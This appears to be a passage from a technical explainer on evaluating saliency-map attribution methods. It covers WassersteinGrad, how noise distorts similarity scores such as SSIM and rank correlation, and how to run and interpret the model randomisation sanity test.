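WassersteinGrad replaces the pixel-by-pixel average with a Wasserstein barycenter. It takes the absolute value of each map and scales it to a total of 1, so that the map resembles a pile of sand spread over the grid. The squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ between two maps is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand costs the square of the distance. The barycenter is the map with the lowest total cost to all the noisy maps $\mu_k$:

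$$\mu^*=\arg\min_\mu\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_2^2(\mu,\mu_k).$$

For the peaks at pixels 3 and 5, a single peak at pixel 4 gives a total squared transport distance of $1+1=2$. The ordinary average, with half a peak at each pixel, gives $2+2=4$, because half of the sand has to move two pixels to match either map. The barycenter is therefore the single peak at pixel 4.

On 100 heavy-rain events, WassersteinGrad was far more stable than SmoothGrad. At one hour ahead, a measure of how much the map's pattern changed with the input was about 21 times lower. The gain in faithfulness was small, with a score of 0.762 at five hours ahead compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad, each with a standard error of about 0.017. Essafouri and colleagues report that WassersteinGrad takes about twice as long to compute as SmoothGrad. It discards the sign of the gradient before combining the maps, so positive and negative noise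 cannot cancel, and the result is not the gradient of a blurred model.

The evidence that the maps really move is incomplete, because random changes in the scores also shift a map's centre of mass. Essafouri and colleagues found that attribution disappeared from some places and reappeared next to them, but their calculation minimises how far attribution moves, so it would match losses with nearby gains even if nothing had moved. Sliding one noisy map across another would be a better test. If the signal has moved, the correlation between the maps should peak at a nonzero shift, and the barycenter is worth the extra computation. If the correlation peaks at zero, plain averaging is adequate.

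## What noise does to similarity scores

Independent noise increases the variance of two saliency maps but, on average, does not change their covariance. Common similarity scores compare the maps' covariance with their variances, so noise can make the maps look unrelated even when their underlying signals agree.

### The formulas

Let $A$ and $B$ be two maps of the same image, such as one from a trained model and one from a randomised copy. Their means are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, their variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and their covariance $\sigma_{AB}$. For one patch, SSIM is

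$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\times\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

The first factor compares the patch means. The second contains the covariance and is close to 1 when the scores in the two patches rise and fall together by similar amounts. The constants prevent division by zero. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) gives their usual values as $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the width of the range of possible scores. Software computes SSIM in a small window around each pixel and averages the results, as *DSSIM* (2022) describes.

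The Spearman rank correlation replaces each score by its rank $R$ within the map and correlates the ranks:

$$\rho_S=\frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}.$$

The normalised error is the mean squared error after dividing each map by the root of its mean square. Each map then has a mean square of 1, so

$$E\left[\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt{E[A^2]}}-\frac{B}{\sqrt{E[B^2]}}\right)^2\right]=2-2\,\frac{\sigma_{AB}+\mu_A\mu_B}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}},$$

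where $E$ stands for an average. Here a higher value means that the maps are more different, and the covariance appears with a minus sign. The fraction on the right is the cosine similarity of the two maps, another common score, so the two measures always rank pairs of maps in the same order.

### Why zero covariance gives the best score

In the model randomisation test, a low SSIM, a low rank correlation or a high error counts as a pass. Binder and colleagues proved that uninformative noise produces such scores. They showed that, for pairs of maps with fixed patch means and zero or positive expected covariance, the expected SSIM is closest to zero when that covariance is zero.

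The proof takes two steps. With the means and variances fixed, only the term $2\sigma_{AB}+C_2$ can change, and it is smallest at $\sigma_{AB}=0$, where it equals $C_2$. The factor with the means cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, because $(|\mu_A|-|\mu_B|)^2\ge 0$ implies $2|\mu_A\mu_B|\le\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. The smallest absolute SSIM is therefore at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

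For scores between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.04, this limit is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01.

The proof uses expected values, but the covariance in a real patch varies by chance. In a 5 × 5 pixel window, the correlation between two unrelated noise patches has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Averaging over thousands of windows cancels most of this variation. Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with maps of Gaussian random numbers and found an average SSIM of 0.0003 and average rank correlations below 0.001 in absolute value.

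Two noisy saliency maps can look the same even when their pixel values don't match, so a viewer might not notice how low their similarity scores are. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives a similar example, with pairs of fine dot patterns that are hard to tell apart by eye but have an SSIM close to zero.

The matching results for the other two scores come from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in the supplement to the published paper. For the rank correlation, the proof is immediate: if the ranks cannot have negative covariance, the lowest possible value is zero, and unrelated ranks reach it. For the normalised error, zero covariance gives the highest value,

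$$2-2\,\frac{\mu_A\mu_B}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}},$$

which is 2 when the means are zero.

A single extreme pixel can make the covariance of two sets of scores negative even when the covariance of their ranks is positive. For example, the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1) have negative covariance but a rank correlation of +0.14. The statement in Binder and colleagues' supplement that the ranks have non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do is therefore too strong. Gradient maps often have a few extreme pixels, so a condition on the scores does not guarantee the same condition on the ranks.

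In randomisation tests by Binder and colleagues, the normalised error of gradient-based methods came close to 2. They find this suspicious because it may indicate heavy shattering noise. A complete change in the signal of a clean map would produce the same value, so the value alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Two equally insensitive methods

Suppose a researcher tests two attribution methods on a trained model and a copy with randomised weights. For both methods, the signals in the two maps have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so randomising the weights changed the signal little. The first method has no noise. The second has a signal share of 0.25, so each of its maps also contains noise with variance 3, independent between the two maps.

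The covariance between the two methods' maps is 0.8, because independent noise does not contribute to it. But each noisy map has a total variance of 4, so their correlation is 0.8/4 = 0.2.

| | Clean method | Noisy method |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the signals | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance of each map | 1 | 4 |
| Covariance between the maps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between the maps | 0.8 | 0.2 |
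| SSIM | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Normalised error | 0.4 | 1.6 |

(The table assumes means of zero. The SSIM values also neglect the constants, and the rank correlations assume normally distributed scores.)

The noisy method appears to pass and the clean one to fail, although both are equally insensitive to the weights. In general, if the signals have correlation $r$ and the maps have signal shares $s_A$ and $s_B$, the observed correlation is

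$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\,\sqrt{s_A s_B}.$$

An observed correlation of 0.2 could come from a signal correlation of 0.8 with a share of 0.25, from 0.4 with a share of 0.5, or from 0.2 with no noise. Binder and colleagues therefore conclude that one cannot use the score to separate the effect of randomising the model from the noise in the method. They recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect, not to rank methods. For a noisy method, even deciding whether randomisation had an effect is unsafe, since noise alone can produce the low score.

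The example depends on the noise in the two maps being independent. If the noise has correlation $c$, and both maps have signal share $s$, the observed correlation becomes $sr+(1-s)c$. With $s=0.25$, unrelated signals ($r=0$) and $c=0.5$, it is 0.375, so a method whose signal has changed completely would seem to keep part of its map.

### When the covariance is negative

The theorems exclude negative covariance, but it occurs in practice. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised all the convolutional and linear layers of a ResNet-50 and compared the maps from before and after. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the average rank correlation of the absolute scores was −0.50, which means that the new map still depends on the old one, with high and low scores partly swapped. Yet if the lowest score counts as best, Grad-CAM++ ranks above every other method in that comparison, and it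 would also rank above a map of random numbers.

A more sensible rule is to prefer the score closest to zero, as *Playing the Network Backward* does, but no method can beat a random map under this rule either. Binder and colleagues likewise note that a random map has a very small absolute SSIM even when negative covariance is allowed.

Negative covariance also limits the argument for signed gradient maps. The class score is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer, so reversing the sign of every random output weight reverses the whole gradient map and the sign of its correlation with the original. If the random weights come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, both versions are equally likely. The positive and negative correlations therefore cancel, and the average over many random draws is zero whether or not the maps are noisy. The same holds for Gradient ×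 Input and Integrated Gradients.

This symmetry would explain why the signed rank correlations of Adebayo and colleagues fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. It also means that a signed gradient could not have an average correlation of 0.8, like the clean method in the example, although it could reach 0.8 in one draw and −0.8 in another. Noise that reduces the signal share to 0.25 would shrink these values to 0.2 and −0.2 and leave the average at zero. Anyone using signed gradients should therefore repeat the randomisation and report the spread of the correlations as well as their average. Guided Backpropagation lacks this symmetry because it discards negative signals during the backward pass, so its signed maps can stay positively correlated on average.

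### Taking absolute values

Many comparisons drop the sign of the scores, which has two opposite effects on similarity. If the scores are normally distributed with mean zero and correlation $r$, the correlation between their absolute values is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}+r\arcsin r-1}{\pi/2-1}.$$

Taking absolute values lowers the clean method's correlation in the example from 0.8 to 0.60, and the noisy method's from 0.2 to 0.035. This increases the clean method's relative advantage, because its correlation goes from 4 times the noisy method's to about 17 times. A correlation of −0.8 also becomes +0.60, since the formula gives the same result for $r$ and $-r$.

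Taking absolute values raises the similarity between two maps when the sizes of the scores follow the same pattern in both. For example, suppose half the pixels in an image are black, with value 0, and half are white, with value 1. The image is multiplied by two independent sets of normally distributed random numbers, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated models. The signed products have a rank correlation of zero. After taking absolute values, the rank correlation is 0.86, because the black pixels share the lowest rank in both maps and all the white pixels rank above them.

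Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they multiplied real inputs by random vectors. They concluded that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially in sparse images such as handwritten digits. Noise in the gradient therefore does not guarantee a low score for Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients fails the randomisation test with absolute scores but passes it with signed ones. Given the symmetry of the output weights, passing with signed scores is weak evidence that the method responds usefully to the weights.

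### Means that are not zero

Maps of absolute values always have a positive mean, and this lowers the highest error that they can reach without negative covariance. If $m$ is the mean of a map divided by its root mean square, and both maps have the same $m$, the normalised error is

$$2\,(1-m^2)(1-r).$$

For the absolute values of normally distributed noise, $m^2$ is 0.64, so two unrelated maps have an error of 0.73 instead of 2. If $m^2$ is 0.8, as it might be for a broad, non-negative map, two unrelated maps have an error of 0.4. The clean signed method in the example has the same error, though its maps had a correlation of 0.8. Normalised errors are therefore comparable only between methods with similar means, and are best reported with $m$.

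The mean can mislead SSIM more seriously. *DSSIM* notes that SSIM is negative only when the covariance is, but this assumes non-negative pixel values. Saliency maps with signs do not meet that condition. Compare a patch that has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04 with its exact negative, in maps scaled to the range from −1 to 1. The width $L$ is 2, so $C_1=0.0004$ and $C_2=0.0036$, and

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{-0.08+0.0004}{0.08+0.0004}\cdot\frac{-0.08+0.0036}{0.08+0.0036}=(-0.99)(-0.91)=0.90.$$

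Both SSIM factors are negative, and their product is close to the highest possible value, so a patch in which every score has changed sign would count as almost unchanged. Anyone who uses SSIM on signed maps should compute the two factors separately or check the result against an ordinary correlation.

### How to scale the maps

Dividing a map by a positive number does not change its correlation with another map, so scaling matters mainly for SSIM and squared errors. Without any scaling, the mean squared error is

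$$E[(A-B)^2]=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2-2\sigma_{AB},$$

and a method whose scores are 10 times as large has an error 100 times as large.

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1. Binder and colleagues object that dividing by the largest absolute value adds variance to the comparison, because the result depends on one pixel. Suppose two models produce maps of 50,000 pixels with a mean square of about 1, and the maps differ only in their largest score, which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Dividing by the maximum makes every other score in the second map half as large as in the first. The root mean square rises only from 1.001 to 1.004, so dividing by it instead changes the other scores by 0.3%.

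Even without such outliers, the maximum is unstable. In maps of 50,000 independent, normally distributed scores, the largest absolute value varies by about 6% from map to map, and the root mean square by about 0.3%. The variance of an estimated quantile shows why. For the $p$-th quantile of $n$ draws with density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$, it is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f\big(F^{-1}(p)\big)^2}.$$

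The supplement omits the square on the density. Without the square, the variance would not grow towards the tail of a normal distribution. Few scores lie in the tail, so the density there is small and the variance is large. Scaling by the 99th percentile is a reasonable compromise, since that percentile varies by only about 0.7% for normally distributed scores.

The standard deviation would be about as stable as the root mean square, but Binder and colleagues prefer the root mean square because it measures distance from zero, and a score of zero means that the pixel did not contribute to the prediction. The standard deviation measures distance from the map's mean, which has no such meaning for most methods. Binder and colleagues also distinguish scaling for measurement from scaling for display, which has to keep the scores within a visible range. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in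 *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, likewise recommend the root mean square over the minimum and maximum.

Scaling by the maximum can even reverse the effect of noise on SSIM. If a few extreme pixels set the scale, the scores in most patches are close to zero. For example, two unrelated maps might have a standard deviation of 0.01 in a typical patch after scaling to the range from −1 to 1. With zero covariance, the second factor of SSIM is 0.0036/(0.0002 + 0.0036), or 0.95. The constant $C_2$ is much larger than the variances, so the two noise maps appear nearly identical. Dividing by the root mean square does not prevent this if the software then sets $L$ to the full range of the scaled map, because the extreme pixels increase $L$ and therefore the constants. It is safer to use the same small $L$ for all maps and report it.

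### Other measures

Noise also lowers scores that compare the order or the largest values of two maps. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses top-k intersection, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two maps have in common, together with cosine similarity and Kendall's rank correlation. Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For normally distributed scores, it is 0.59 for the clean method in the example and 0.13 for the noisy one. If $k$ is 10% of the pixels, the top-k overlap is about 56% for the clean method and 17% for the noisy one, where chance alone would give 10%.

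Combining similarity scores doesn't remove the effect of noise. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) averages top-k accuracy, Spearman correlation and ordinary correlation into one measure, but independent noise lowers all three.

Random maps also score close to zero on the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), although this method seems more promising because it describes shapes. HOG divides a map into cells and records how strongly the scores in each cell change in each direction. Researchers then correlate the histograms of two maps. The correlations between random maps are low because noise has no stable directions to record. Adebayo and colleagues found an average HOG correlation of −0.001 between maps of Gaussian noise and 0.078 between maps of uniform noise.

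*Playing the Network Backward* omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, but it reports HOG and Spearman correlations, to which much the same argument applies. After full randomisation, the HOG correlation on VGG-16 was 0.009 for the gradient and 0.101 for SmoothGrad. On ResNet-50, it was 0.134 for the gradient and 0.214 for SmoothGrad. Smoothing raised the similarity in both convolutional networks, as expected if noise had been lowering it, but made no real difference in a vision transformer.

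HOG also introduces a bias. LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and estimate how hiding each patch affects the output. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's maps from before and after randomisation had a HOG correlation of 0.87 but a rank correlation of only 0.08. The superpixels' scores had changed almost completely, but the borders between them had not moved, because they depend only on the image. On ResNet-50, both methods produced constant maps after randomisation. *Playing the Network Backward* assigns these a similarity of zero by convention, so a constant map gets the best possible score.

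Transport distances err in the opposite direction, making unrelated noise maps look similar. The earth mover's distance is like the Wasserstein distance in WassersteinGrad, but it averages the distance that attribution travels instead of the squared distance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses it to compare a map with a known correct answer, after taking absolute scores and scaling both maps to the same total. Two unrelated noise maps scaled this way have almost the same total in every neighbourhood, so attribution needs to travel only a few pixels to turn one into the other.

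Noise also makes real changes look smaller when measured by transport distance. Suppose a bright spot moves 100 pixels after the model's weights are randomised. If the spot holds all the attribution, the distance is 100 pixels. If it holds a quarter, and the rest is an even background in both maps, the distance is 25. A noisy method that responds strongly to the weights could therefore fail a randomisation test based on transport, whereas a noisy method that ignores them could pass one based on correlation. Reporting both measures would reveal some of these cases, because noise makes maps look less similar by correlation but more similar by transport distance.

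No study appears to have added known amounts of noise to saliency maps and tracked the effect on top-k overlap or transport distance. A simple experiment would start with a smooth method, add independent noise to its maps until the signal share falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, and recompute each score.

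## Running and reading the model randomisation test

The model randomisation test compares the saliency maps of a trained network with those of a copy with random weights. Besides noise, its outcome depends on how the researcher randomises the weights, which similarity score they use and which task the network performs.

### The procedure

Adebayo and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In top-down randomisation, which they called cascading, they randomised the layers one by one from output to input, without restoring those already randomised. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

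*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* divided Inception v3 into 17 blocks and replaced each block's weights, biases and batch normalisation variables with draws from a truncated normal distribution, which leaves out extreme values. Draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results. The paper also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After each block or layer was randomised, the maps were scaled to the range from −1 to 1 and compared with the originals by Spearman correlation, once using signed scores and once using their absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs, the paper also reported SSIM, computed in 5-pixel windows, and the HOG correlation.

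The size of the new weights can affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 for their small convolutional network, while a ReLU layer with 1,000 inputs needs about 0.045 to keep its signals at a stable size. In a network without biases, smaller weights shrink the gradient but do not change which units are on, so the scaled map stays the same. If the network has random biases, they come to dominate the shrinking signals, so the same units switch on for every image and the gradient shatters less.

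In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit the signals from randomised layers. Anyone who publishes a randomisation test should therefore state how they drew the new weights and what they did with the stored averages.

### What changed and what did not

As in the junco example, randomisation changed the gradient maps but not the Guided Backpropagation maps on every network and dataset. It also changed Grad-CAM maps, but not those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The scores for Grad-CAM differed, however. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods, so a researcher who used only SSIM would have failed it too.

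Part of the result for Guided Backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps from changing when randomisation reached the early layers. With another implementation, they still found Guided Backpropagation maps on VGG-16 almost unchanged after randomising the output layer and some of the convolutional layers. The original finding therefore holds for later layers, but the published maps change too little once the early layers are also randomised.

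A convolutional network can also highlight edges without learning anything. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. Within a uniform area, the ReLU is on everywhere or off everywhere, so all the pixels get the same score. The scores differ only where the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which is mostly at edges. Trained and random networks can therefore produce similar maps simply because both apply convolutions to the same image.

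### Signs and black pixels

Different scores led to opposite conclusions about Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The outline of the junco remained visible in both maps after several blocks were randomised, and the absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected this similarity to the original maps. But the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

The dispute over signs began with an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for Integrated Gradients, this result came from the analysis, which dropped the signs and included pixels whose score is zero by definition.

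With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels have a score of zero in both maps, and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho_S=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

For $p=0.8$ this is 0.98, which agrees with the correlation of nearly 1 in the original experiment.

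When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the absolute correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. They then multiplied the digits by unrelated random vectors instead of gradients and found an average correlation of 0.424. Multiplying by the input therefore accounts for nearly all of the remaining similarity. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

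The signed result is weak evidence of useful sensitivity, because the random signs of the output weights would produce it anyway. The value of 0.424 is more useful because it is the absolute correlation expected when the gradients have nothing in common. A result clearly above 0.424 would mean that some of the gradient's pattern had survived randomisation.

Scaling every map to the same range for display can hide a real change in the scores. For example, Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as they randomised the network, which maps scaled this way do not show. They examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and did not argue that the method is trustworthy.

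*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the input factor on a photograph. After randomisation, SSIM for Integrated Gradients was about twice as high with the factor as without it. The paper found no such effect in BERT, a language model. BERT has hundreds of input values for each word, and adding up their scores largely cancels the factor's influence. Test results on images therefore may not hold for text.

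### Dependence on the task

A trained network and a random one can produce similar maps because both respond to the only object in the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the test on MNIST and perhaps on ImageNet. A correct map for a handwritten 3 should highlight the 3, and a random network's map may highlight it too. The maps would then be similar because of the task, even if the method depended on the weights.

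They designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of one in two digits, on average, and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. For photographs, they placed images of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They divided the classes into two groups, and the label depended only on the object from the first group.

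On all these tasks, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the paired photographs, its maps highlighted both objects when the ResNet-18 was random or had only ordinary ImageNet training. After further training on the pairs, the map highlighted only the object that determined the label. The plain gradient did the same, so these tasks gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation.

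The experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on the model. They do not show that the method works on ordinary photographs, where randomising the later layers still hardly changes its maps. Yona and Greenfeld show only example maps, without similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. They conclude that passing the test may not be enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

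### Whether randomising adds noise

Replacing the weights may both erase what the network learned and make the map noisier. A fully re-initialised network is in the state the shattering theorems describe, and Binder and colleagues drew their new weights with the variance of $2/N$ that those theorems assume.

Suppose that randomisation leaves the signal in a map unchanged and that the trained model's map has a signal share of 0.5. If the randomised model's map has the same share, the correlation between the maps is 0.5. If randomisation lowers that share to 0.1, the correlation falls to $\sqrt{0.5\times0.1}=0.22$. The method would then appear more sensitive to the weights, although the signal had not changed.

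Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiment. They randomised an Inception network from the top and measured infidelity, the average squared error when the saliency scores are used to predict a change in output. For Integrated Gradients, they used the change in output between the baseline and the image. Exact scores add up to this change, so any infidelity comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps.

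| Last part randomised | Infidelity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| Output layer | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Mixed_7 blocks, near the output | 1,234 | 0.36 |
| Mixed_6 blocks | 12,700,000 | 0.38 |
| Mixed_5 blocks | 827,000 | 0.40 |
| First convolution | 1,360,000 | 0.32 |

They think the random weights made the learned function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so the steps approximated the integral less well. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus lowered the infidelity considerably, which supports this explanation.

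However, infidelity also depends on the scale of the model's output. If every class score becomes 1,000 times as large, infidelity rises by a factor of a million, even if the maps look the same. A change in scale would also explain why infidelity fell by a factor of 44 after the first step. Maximum sensitivity, which should rise if the maps become noisier, never exceeded 0.45. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add that the result depends on how they drew the weights, and they saw no such rise in BERT. Some increase in noise is plausible, but much of the rise in infidelity could come from larger outputs.

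Bansal and colleagues measured gradient maps in ordinary trained classifiers that were already so unrepeatable that randomisation could hardly make them worse. Randomisation could even reduce the noise in some models, because wide random networks without batch normalisation can have strongly correlated gradients for similar images. Determining how randomisation affects the noise requires measuring the signal share of the map for both the trained and the randomised model.

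### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues ran the randomisation test and their occlusion test on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images. For the randomisation test, they divided each map by its root mean square and computed SSIM and the normalised error. For the occlusion test, they found the 30 patches with the highest average scores, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and tracked the predicted probability. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide.

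In the randomisation test, where a larger change counts as better, the maps from the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients changed more than those from Guided Backpropagation and LRP. The order reversed in the occlusion test, where blurring the patches that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants scored highest reduced the predicted probability substantially more than blurring the patches that the other three methods scored highest.

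Pixel noise alone may not explain the gradient's poor result under occlusion. Averaging over a 15 × 15 pixel patch divides the variance of independent noise by 225, so a broad signal should still stand out unless its positive and negative scores cancel within the patch.

The occlusion test also has biases. Blurring changes patches with edges and fine texture the most, and hardly changes a clear sky. A map that marks edges will therefore tend to select the patches where blurring does the most damage, even if the method ignores the model. An edge detector would have shown how large this advantage is, but Binder and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. Sixt and colleagues also point out that most images in the usual datasets contain objects of only one class. A map that always highlights the most prominent object can then do well, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

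### What survives top-down randomisation

Binder and colleagues argue that a clean, faithful map should stay partly similar because top-down randomisation preserves part of the model's behaviour. They write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the untouched lower layers and $g$ the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the output, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation.

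To illustrate this, they randomised all layers of VGG-16 above layer 12, using five different random seeds, and computed LRP maps. Flat areas such as a lake and grass stayed irrelevant, while facial features and the outline of a fish remained visible. A map of the total activation at layer 12 showed a similar pattern, even though it did not involve the upper layers.

A modest number of ignored pixels can raise the score. If $\phi$ ignores 20% of the pixels, the formula for shared zeros gives an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.48, even when the other pixels' scores are unrelated. This argument weakens as randomisation moves down the network and no longer applies once every layer is random.

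Skip connections also preserve part of the output. Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolution near the end of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with their original values. They split the LRP map into the part that came through the skip connection and the part that came through the random convolution. Only the second part changed much, and it was the weaker of the two, so the complete map hardly changed.

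This second argument applies best to independent randomisation. In top-down randomisation, the output layer is random from the first step, so the original class scores are lost even if skip connections still carry features through the random blocks.

A third argument concerns strongly active channels. Suppose that a unit receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, that every large activation is at least $K$ times as large as every small one, and that the weights are normally distributed with mean zero. Each group's total contribution to the unit is then also normally distributed, and the ratio of the two totals follows a Cauchy distribution. Binder and colleagues use this to prove that, when the large activations make a positive total contribution, the small ones exceed it with a probability of at most

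$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

For $K=5$ and groups of equal size, the probability is 6%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is 17%. If the sign of the contributions is ignored, these probabilities double to 13% and 34%. Random weights therefore easily change the sign of a channel's contribution, but strongly active channels usually still contribute the most. This is another reason absolute scores survive randomisation better than signed ones.

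Binder and colleagues connect this result to saliency maps by proving that, for some methods, an input that makes a larger positive contribution to a unit also gets a score at least as large. This holds for Gradient × Input, for LRP-β, and for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. It does not hold for the plain gradient, because the derivative of $w_ix_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, however large $x_i$ is. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect a faithful gradient map to stay similar after randomisation.

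The theorem also covers only a single unit and does not predict how similar two maps should be. The evidence for whole networks consists of example maps. If a method's maps before and after randomisation have an SSIM of 0.9, we cannot tell from the theorem alone whether they are similar because of strong activations or because the method ignores the upper layers.

### Methods that ignore the later layers

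Sixt and colleagues give a mathematical reason to treat high similarity as a warning. LRP-β with $\beta=0$ and several related methods propagate relevance using only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

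For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the first unit, the shares after five layers are 0.505 and 0.495. If it all starts in the second, they are 0.495 and 0.505. The top of the network determines where the relevance starts, but the starting point makes almost no difference to the shares at the bottom.

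To measure this effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed each back to the input, and computed the cosine similarity of the results. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation methods, including Guided Backpropagation. The exceptions were DeepLift and the basic LRP rule. An LRP variant that gives negative contributions a large weight also converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

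They also compared the trained network's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, LRP with $\beta=0$ gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Binder and colleagues' arguments do not explain this result, because no weights are random and independent noise could only have lowered the similarity. The network gives the two classes different scores, so maps that explain those scores should differ too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports another clear case, in which maps from an LRP variant called SplitLRP kept a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. These layers turn features into class scores, so the pixel ranking hardly depended on how the network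 chose between classes.

These findings do not apply to every form of LRP. One common combination uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and LRP-β in the convolutional ones. Its maps on VGG-16 changed under randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that the changes mostly made regions stronger or weaker without highlighting different details. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

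Guided Backpropagation fails for a related reason. In a random network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$, the gradient is the sum of $v_iw_i$ over the active units. Each of these units has a weight vector $w_i$ with a positive dot product with the image $x$, but the output weights $v_i$ are positive and negative equally often, so the components along $x$ largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the active units with positive $v_i$, so their components along $x$ add up and the map resembles the image.

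Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved a general version of this for wide random networks with one hidden layer, covering Guided Backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and the LRP rule with $\beta=0$. They interpret the maps as showing which input information the model uses, and argue that this explains why these methods do well on occlusion tests. But if a random network's map also reproduces the image, a trained network's map resembling the image is not evidence that the network uses the highlighted parts.

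These results are compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's because their trained and random networks differed in every layer, including the early layers, which Guided Backpropagation maps depend on.

### Whether a change in the noise counts as sensitivity

A defender of the test can object that the weights and the image completely determine the gradient noise, so computing the gradient twice gives the same map. If new weights produce a different noise pattern, the map does depend on the weights.

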